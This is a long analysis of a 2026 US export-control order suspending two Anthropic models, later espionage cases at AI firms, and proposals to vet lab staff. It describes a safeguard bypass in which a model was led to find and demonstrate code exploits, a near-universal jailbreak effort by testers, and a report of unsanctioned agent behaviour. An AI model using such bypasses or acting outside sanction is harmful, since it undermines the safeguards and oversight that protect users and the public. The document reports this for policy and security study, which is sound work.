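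Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered "any foreign national", which would include green-card holders. But the government's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, used the narrower definition in export law, according to Harvard Law Review. The order therefore applied to Anthropic researchers on H-1B visas but not to those with green cards.

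Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list, which Lutnick could change at any time, included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for the next four days foreign researchers at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

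On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still working with the government to give Glasswing's foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

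### Two accounts of the cause

Lutnick's first letter said the reason for the order was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. The letter did not explain what those services would do with the models or mention any weakness in Anthropic's safeguards.

In public, officials talked mostly about the safeguards, which researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found a way to bypass. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the bypass, which led to a series of White House meetings on June 12. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic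 export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) reports that an anonymous source told the news site Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. This possible reason would fit the letter's stated ground much better than the bypass does, but it rests on one unnamed person. Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30 do not mention it.

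Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fullest later explanation to a House committee in July. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, since renamed CAISSI.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it, which defenders do every day. On June 12, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too,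 including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a Chinese spy agency could have done everything described in Amazon's report without Fable 5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but outside experts largely took its side. More than 100 of them argued in an open letter on June 14 that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Sacks described a working "cyber weapon", but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had produced test scripts that someone could turn into a demonstration of an attack.

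The government had better reason to worry about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, than about Amazon's, which unlocked one kind of task. A few days before the order, the head of red-teaming at the UK AISI said its cyber team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack. Anthropic said that no tester had completed one, though it expected that someone eventually would. It also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing anything, because nobody knows how to prevent all narrow jailbreaks.

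A nationality rule is a poor remedy for a bypass, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Anthropic resolved the dispute by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. None of Lutnick's three conditions concerned the nationality of Anthropic's staff. This suggests that foreign employees were not the main target, and that the order affected them because Commerce's only quick way to stop a release under export law was to restrict foreigners.

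Politics may have played a part too. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request.

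### The legal grounds and the objections

The letter relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On June 18 two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that section's interagency and public-notice process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. BIS normally uses such letters that way, but it remains unclear whether a control based on section 4817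 must also go through the interagency and public-notice process.

The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but calls the use of the section against every foreign person in the world "without precedent". A Canadian who tests models in San Francisco has no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agency might work through a Canadian's account, but the same is true of an American's.

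Another objection is that using a model may not be an export. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. The letter also seems to depend on a power that BIS would get only from the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in Congress.

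Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology" under the EAR, since Lutnick's letter named no other item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use. Harvard Law Review adds that the EAR exempt software already widely disseminated. Fable 5 might have qualified because it had been on general release for three days, but Mythos 5 presumably would not have.

These objections are much stronger for customers than for staff. Some employees work directly with model weights, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. They never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign staff but not ordinary users. A court might therefore have struck down the ban on customers but left some of Anthropic's foreign interpretability researchers barred from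 their work. The government would still have had to explain why a military-intelligence rule should apply to, say, a British researcher.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built litigation software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint accused Commerce of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The complaint also raised the argument that Fable 5 or its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, and no court ruled on the order's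 legality.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". There is no ruling that the next company to receive such a letter can rely on.

### What happened to Anthropic's safety staff

The table shows who needed a license at each stage, whether or not Anthropic had switched the model back on.

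| Person or body | June 12 to 25 | June 26 to 29 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee, US citizen or green-card holder | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |
| Anthropic employee, foreign person | License for both models | License for Fable 5 | No license needed |
| Foreign employee of an approved US organization | License for both models | License for Fable 5 | No license needed |
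| UK AISI | License for both models | License for both models | No license needed |

According to Just Security, Anthropic prevented its foreign-person employees from using the two models. The company has not published how many people this affected, but Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of its employees are foreign nationals. US-person staff presumably kept their access, since the company had to train the new classifier and compare Fable 5 with other models while the order was in force.

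If the Chinese graduate with an H-1B visa had been a safety tester at Anthropic, the June 12 letter would have barred the graduate from using Fable 5 even to correct a line of code. Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, a cautious lab would have kept the graduate away from the transcripts of chemical-weapons tests but allowed most other work. The graduate could still have worked on Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, but safety teams usually most want to study the newest model. A license would have been little help, because approval would probably have taken longer than the order lasted.

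Rozenshtein warned on June 15 that controlling the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The concern was realistic. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving people from other teams, and they were probably not all US persons. The June 26 exemption did little to help them, because it covered Mythos 5 and the bypass was in Fable 5. Anthropic still finished the new classifier within 18 days, though losing its foreign staff may have slowed the work.

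Management's explanation to employees changed several times, according to NDTV's summary of the New York Times report. Some staff first heard that the problem was foreign companies getting access, and others later heard that it was a serious security flaw. One employee wrote, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Foreign employees had another reason to worry because their access to the company's best models now depended on negotiations in Washington.

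The order came too late to disrupt most of the planned evaluations. Before launch, the US government, the UK AISI and several private organizations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. But testing continues after launch, and ordinary users who look for bypasses can find some that the official testers missed. When Anthropic cut off all its customers, it also cut off independent researchers who relied on public access, whatever their nationality. The order therefore interrupted part of the search for the kind of flaw that worried the government. CAISI could keep testing, and its citizens-only hiring rule meant that the order did not affect its staff.

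### Foreign testers

The order covered the UK AISI, even though the institute had helped test Fable 5 a few weeks earlier. Harvard Law Review notes that "foreign person" in the EAR includes organizations not incorporated in the United States. The letter also required a license for every destination abroad, so an American working for AISI in London would not have been exempt. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists non-US safety institutes among those such limits restrict.

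Published accounts do not make clear whether AISI still had access on June 12, or whether Commerce gave it a license. The June 26 exemption would not have covered AISI, because the approved organizations were all American. AISI worked with Mythos 5 later in the summer and published a report on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the model.

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later because of the order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

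Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although comparable US organizations did get access, according to the Financial Times. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its US counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

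Anthropic has not explained its decision, which came two months after the June controls ended. The company may have become wary of sharing new models abroad after promising to work with Washington on protocols for future releases, or it may equally have had a reason specific to this model. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American labs, but OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Even if AISI can easily hire and vet a foreigner, that person may still have nothing to test if an American company or the US government withholds the model.

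### The reported plan to bar foreign employees

Before June, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, according to a report by the news site The Information, cited by Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2.

The Information also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, messaged staff on the weekend after the Anthropic letter. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI had made a strong case to officials that keeping a lead in AI requires recruiting top talent regardless of nationality. The message supports the claim that companies lobbied, but it does not show how close officials came to adopting a ban. It is also unclear whether the ban would have included green-card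 holders, which matters greatly to labs because many long-serving foreign researchers have green cards.

Such a ban would make more sense against theft by insiders than the Anthropic order did against a bypass. Insurance Journal carried a Bloomberg report of growing concern in Washington that adversaries might steal model weights and that AI companies were not guarding enough against their own staff. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican on a committee that oversees export controls, had asked officials that month how the government could protect weights. Barring foreigners from access to weights would at least affect some of the people who could steal them, but barring them from all use of a frontier model would go much further and stop foreign engineers from using it for routine work. Albergotti thought applying the Anthropic order to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models,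 because so many foreigners work on them. This seems exaggerated, since US persons could continue the work, but the labs would lose the use of much of their technical staff.

The administration has not been consistent about excluding foreign nationals. A week before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that allows agencies to help AI companies vet their employees. Vetting would be largely pointless if the government meant to exclude every foreign national.

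In July Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. For the time being, he pointed to the June 2 executive order, under which developers can choose to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. But he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, using a Control List category for items it has not yet classified. Labs would then know in advance which models their foreign staff needed a license to use.

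Outsiders can't easily tell how often BIS uses this power, because it sends is-informed letters privately instead of publishing a rule. The public learned of Anthropic's letter because the company announced it within hours. The four House members asked Lutnick whether any other developer had received one.

A lab can prepare for such a letter by keeping a record of which employees are foreign persons and by building a way to cut off their access without shutting down the model for everyone. It would also want enough US persons on each safety team to continue the work, which gives it a reason to favor US persons in hiring even when no order is in force.

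## Espionage cases at AI companies

US prosecutors have charged five engineers in three notable cases involving secrets from companies that develop AI. By December 2026, only Linwei Ding of Google had been convicted, for stealing trade secrets rather than spying. None of the five is known to have held a safety role, and prosecutors have not accused any of them of copying model weights. Even so, the cases are some of the best public evidence about whom a hiring rule would have kept out.

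### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He was a Chinese citizen living in California, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He worked on software for GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, so he had legitimate access to at least some of what he took.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While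 still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, then founded another, Zhisuan, and served as its chief executive.

According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding got around Google's monitoring by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023 a colleague scanned his badge at the office door, which made it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

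Google noticed a later batch of uploads that month. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. A few weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

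In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They pointed to presentations in which he cited China's national AI policies, and to his application to a government talent program in Shanghai. In the application, he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. The FBI called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

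On August 20, less than seven months after that conviction, trial judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

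The proven beneficiaries are therefore Ding and his company, not the Chinese state. Hess (2026) likewise wrote in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the theft was apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese startups, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law does not require a foreign government's involvement.

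### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it.

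Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty in November. Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, scheduled Alfozan's for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Most of the evidence they have described concerns the device. They allege that before it appeared, Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask where OpenAI's leaders sat and met. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. Cameras showed him near the room on several dates, and on October 5 he went in and seemed to look behind the television. That day OpenAI's security staff found his unattended bag, which held his ID and a second,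 similar recorder, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*.

OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

Prosecutors alleged the link to Saudi Arabia in the dispute over bail, not in the charge. They wrote in a memo that Alfozan had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative there. Alfozan replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket home for October 12, at the start of his parental leave. Prosecutors added that the Saudi government had paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a Saudi military officer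 rebooked them after Alfozan's arrest.

The defense has an innocent explanation for much of this. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the flight was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The lawyer also said the officer was a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife, who left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report citing the Wall Street Journal.

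Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. He was troubled that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the entire bail, whatever the amount. On November 24 he agreed to release Alfozan with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to put up half of a $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The ruling covered only bail, and prosecutors have said that further charges are possible. But they have not yet publicly shown that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for a recording or received one.

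### Chip-security files and a trip to Iran

The third case concerns processor security and cryptography rather than AI, though Google was one of the victims. In February 2026 a grand jury in San Jose indicted sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, for conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. According to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the sisters sent Google's files to channels on a messaging platform while working at Google, and some files later reached work devices at two other companies.

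Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. Prosecutors allege that she then signed a statement falsely claiming she had shared nothing outside the company. They say the couple spent months photographing computer screens, which leaves no trace on a company's network. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 pictures of Khosravi's work screen, which prosecutors say someone opened in Iran on one of her devices.

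The Justice Department did not give the three defendants' citizenship when it announced the charges. It said confidential data had gone to Iran but did not charge economic espionage, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the alleged theft was meant to help the Iranian government. All three are presumed innocent.

### Which rules would have stopped them?

In none of these cases has a court found that a US citizen was working for a foreign government. A court did find this in an older case at Twitter, which was not an AI company but drew on the same Silicon Valley workforce. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He had looked up private details of accounts that criticized the Saudi government. Prosecutors also charged a Saudi engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands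 of accounts, but he had left for Saudi Arabia in 2015.

The table assumes that the allegations in the two open cases are true.

| Case | Bar on Chinese citizens | Bar on all foreign nationals | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft) | Yes | Yes | Partly: he needed some of the files for his job |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, denies it) | No | Yes | Probably, if the door had enforced them |
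| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi (charged) | Presumably not | Depends on their citizenship | Partly: people can photograph what they may read |
| Abouammo, Twitter (convicted) | No | No | Probably: his job did not require the data |

A bar on Chinese citizens would have stopped only Ding. Even he might have escaped a rule limited to "foreign persons" if he had a green card. A bar on all foreign nationals would have stopped more of these cases, but it would also have excluded many more staff.

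Access limits would have helped in every case, though they might not have fully prevented any of them. Their main weakness is that they cannot stop theft by an employee who needs the material for work. Google could have reduced what Ding was able to steal by keeping him away from the designs of chips he did not work on, but someone needed access to the GPU files. A company depends on noticing unusual behavior to catch theft by that person. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone installed it. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, although he had sent them to an account on Google's own cloud.

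A background check at hiring would probably have missed Ding too, because he joined Google in 2019 and the talks with Chinese companies disclosed at trial began in 2022. But the royal's messages to Alfozan date from 2025, the year OpenAI hired him, so a question about foreign contacts might have revealed them if he had answered honestly.

These are also only the cases that investigators discovered. A professional intelligence officer would probably be more careful than Ding, who described his company's plans to investors. These cases may therefore be better evidence about opportunists than about the spies governments fear most.

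### The case for treating nationality as a risk

The best argument for extra caution about Chinese citizens is that the Chinese government can put pressure on even an honest person. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law lets intelligence agencies request this help and punishes people who obstruct them, and it makes no explicit exception for citizens living abroad. A Chinese citizen doing interpretability research in San Francisco could therefore face a legal demand that a Canadian colleague would not.

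China cannot easily enforce that law in California, so its force depends on what the researcher has left at home, which for many people is their parents. Chinese officials have used relatives to press people they accuse of corruption to return. In 2017 people working for the government flew a former official's elderly father to New Jersey to persuade his son to go back, and in 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over that campaign. Officials might use the same tactic to get the weights of a leading AI model.

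Prosecutors alleged in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* that China also uses talent programs to give researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in exchange for passing on what they know. The Justice Department has said that about 80 percent of its economic-espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

This argument gives a lab a strong reason to consider where an employee's family lives, but a weaker reason to exclude people by citizenship, because some sources of pressure don't depend on citizenship. The duty under the intelligence law formally ends when someone becomes an American citizen, but the Chinese government can still pressure that person's parents in Shanghai. It could also pressure the Chinese in-laws of a native-born American. Money appeals to people of any origin. Charles Lieber, a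 US-born Harvard chemist, joined China's best-known talent program, and a jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about it.

The AI cases do not show coercion either. Ding seems to have wanted to get rich, and he applied to the Shanghai program only in late 2023, months after he had copied most of the files. No prosecutor has publicly alleged that China threatened the family of an AI company's employee. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because someone who gives in to a threat has good reason to keep quiet. The 80 percent figure counts allegations, so it would have included Ding's espionage charges, and it partly reflects where the FBI has looked.

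Even when one group poses a much higher risk than another, most of its members are innocent. Suppose a lab has 200 Chinese employees and 800 others, and that one in 1,000 of the others would steal secrets for a foreign state, compared with one in 100 of the Chinese employees. These rates are invented, and they probably favor exclusion more than the real ones would. The lab should expect two thieves among its Chinese employees and about one among the rest. Excluding all 200 would prevent most of the expected thefts, but 198 of those excluded would have done nothing wrong. A manager might accept that trade for the few jobs that involve moving model weights, but applying the same rule to ordinary evaluation work would exclude a fifth of the lab's staff.

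### Threats that a nationality rule misses

Intelligence services of countries other than China also recruit employees. The Twitter case involved Saudi Arabia, a US partner, so a rule that barred only citizens of adversaries such as China would have admitted both Alzabarah and Alfozan.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. North Korea has placed many remote workers in American companies under false identities, often stolen from US citizens, which would satisfy a citizenship rule. Some Americans have helped, including Christina Chapman of Arizona, who kept company laptops in her home so that North Korean workers would appear to be in the United States.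 In 2025 a judge sentenced her to more than eight years in prison.

Outsiders can also target a company's employees. Prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military.

Other thefts don't require an employee's help. The New York Times later reported that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice that rules about whom Anthropic hires would not have affected.

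### How companies and the government responded

AI companies have started hiring people to catch spies. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Reuters compiled these figures from Revelio Labs workforce data, so they depend on how Revelio classifies jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI were also growing quickly during this period, which may explain some of the increase.

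Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, more than nearly all federal employees earn, and many of the obvious candidates come from government. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and a former FBI agent runs its corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its staff. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that there aren't enough people with relevant experience to meet demand.

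Companies have also changed their buildings. OpenAI now has separate access rules for its public and private meeting rooms and has installed turnstiles, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Constantin. At Meta, the lab that builds its most advanced models has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures apply regardless of nationality and address the kind of access that Alfozan allegedly used, but they would have done little to stop Ding, who could copy files from his own laptop. Anthropic says it also uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese employees are monitored more closely than others.

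*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's attempts to steal technology. The 2025 charges against Ding came through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, in which Justice Department prosecutors and Commerce Department export-control officials worked together to keep critical technology from hostile states. The strike force has reportedly disbanded since then.

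DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives complain the help is often one-sided. This matters because when a foreign intelligence service approaches a researcher at a conference, the company may find out only if the researcher reports it or an agency passes on a warning.

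## Proposals to screen lab staff: by access level or by nationality

AI companies are already looking for spies among their staff, but people disagree about whom they should scrutinize. Some would base vetting on the access a job gives, so that an engineer who can copy model weights faces far more scrutiny than a recruiter, regardless of citizenship. Others would exclude or limit people because of their citizenship or visa.

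Support for screening lab staff by access level comes mainly from export lawyers and security specialists. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel set out one version in Just Security in July 2026, eight days after the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard proposed another. Contributors to the draft included the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. Calls for nationality limits come mostly from politicians and campaigners.

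### What a technology control plan contains

Khawam and Schnabel start from the technology control plan, which chipmakers, defense contractors and universities have used for decades to keep controlled technology from unlicensed foreign persons. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan. The table gives examples of what each might involve at an AI lab.

| Element | Possible form at an AI lab |
|---|---|
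| Management commitment | A senior executive signs the plan and answers for breaches |
| Physical security | Locked rooms for weapons-related evaluations |
| Information security | Separate permissions for each model, with logs of prompts and outputs |
| Personnel screening | Checks of immigration status, blacklists and, for sensitive jobs, foreign contacts |
| Training | Lessons for testers on recognizing a controlled answer and reporting it |
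| Self-evaluation | Regular audits of who reached what |

Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a company that wants a deemed-export license must submit a plan for keeping the technology from foreign persons the license does not cover. BIS also asks for all the employee's citizenships and permanent residencies, any military service (even if compulsory), and an explanation for each gap in their education or work history. Its policy is to approve the license if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The employee then certifies in writing that they understand the terms, and the employer reports every year on the employee's visa and job. The requirement ends if the employee gets a green card.

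Whether someone needs a license therefore depends on their nationality, and their personal history is one factor in whether it is granted. Even a plan that sorts staff by access level has to record their nationality. Ohio University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* lists the nationality of everyone on a project that falls under the arms rules. It also covers security after the project ends, which an AI lab would need too, because departing staff remember what they learned.

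### Three tiers of scrutiny

Khawam and Schnabel propose that a lab run only two quick checks on most employees, to establish whether they are foreign persons and whether their names are on government blacklists. Staff who query unreleased models, or who test models for weapons or hacking abilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire. The lab would judge them by standards adapted from the government's clearance guidelines and keep checking them afterwards.

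The contacts review draws on a provision of the ITAR that lets approved organizations abroad share US defense data with employees of other nationalities. The employer can screen these employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China, but nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. Substantive contacts include regular travel, business or financial ties, and continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals.

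Applied literally, this test would flag any Chinese engineer who phones their parents every week, and with them nearly all of a lab's Chinese staff and many Chinese-born Americans. It would be fairer than a nationality rule only if the reviewer found out what the relatives do for a living, whether any official has approached them, and whether the employee would report such an approach. Few managers can judge such answers well, which is one reason labs have started hiring people from intelligence agencies.

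The middle tier may also be much larger than it looks. If a company's engineers use an unreleased model for everyday coding, most of its technical staff "query unreleased models" and would need the contacts review. A lab could keep the tier small by treating routine use with the model's safeguards on differently from testing with them off.

### How SEAD-4 judges a person

The clearance guidelines are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the director of national intelligence issued in 2016 as a common standard for federal agencies. The Department of Energy (2017), which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, replaced the older guidelines in its own rules with the SEAD-4 text.

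Agencies decide how deeply to investigate without using SEAD-4, by estimating how much damage someone in the post could do, as the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains. Officials then use SEAD-4 to evaluate the findings. Its 13 guidelines cover such matters as allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, debts, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. According to RAND, officials weigh favorable and unfavorable facts together, and no single problem automatically disqualifies anyone.

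The guideline on foreign influence matters most for a lab with many foreign staff. Officials consider whether someone's relatives, friends or property abroad could divide their loyalties or expose them to pressure, and which country is involved. The Pentagon board that hears appeals from contractors' employees has put a "very heavy burden" on applicants with close family in a hostile country.

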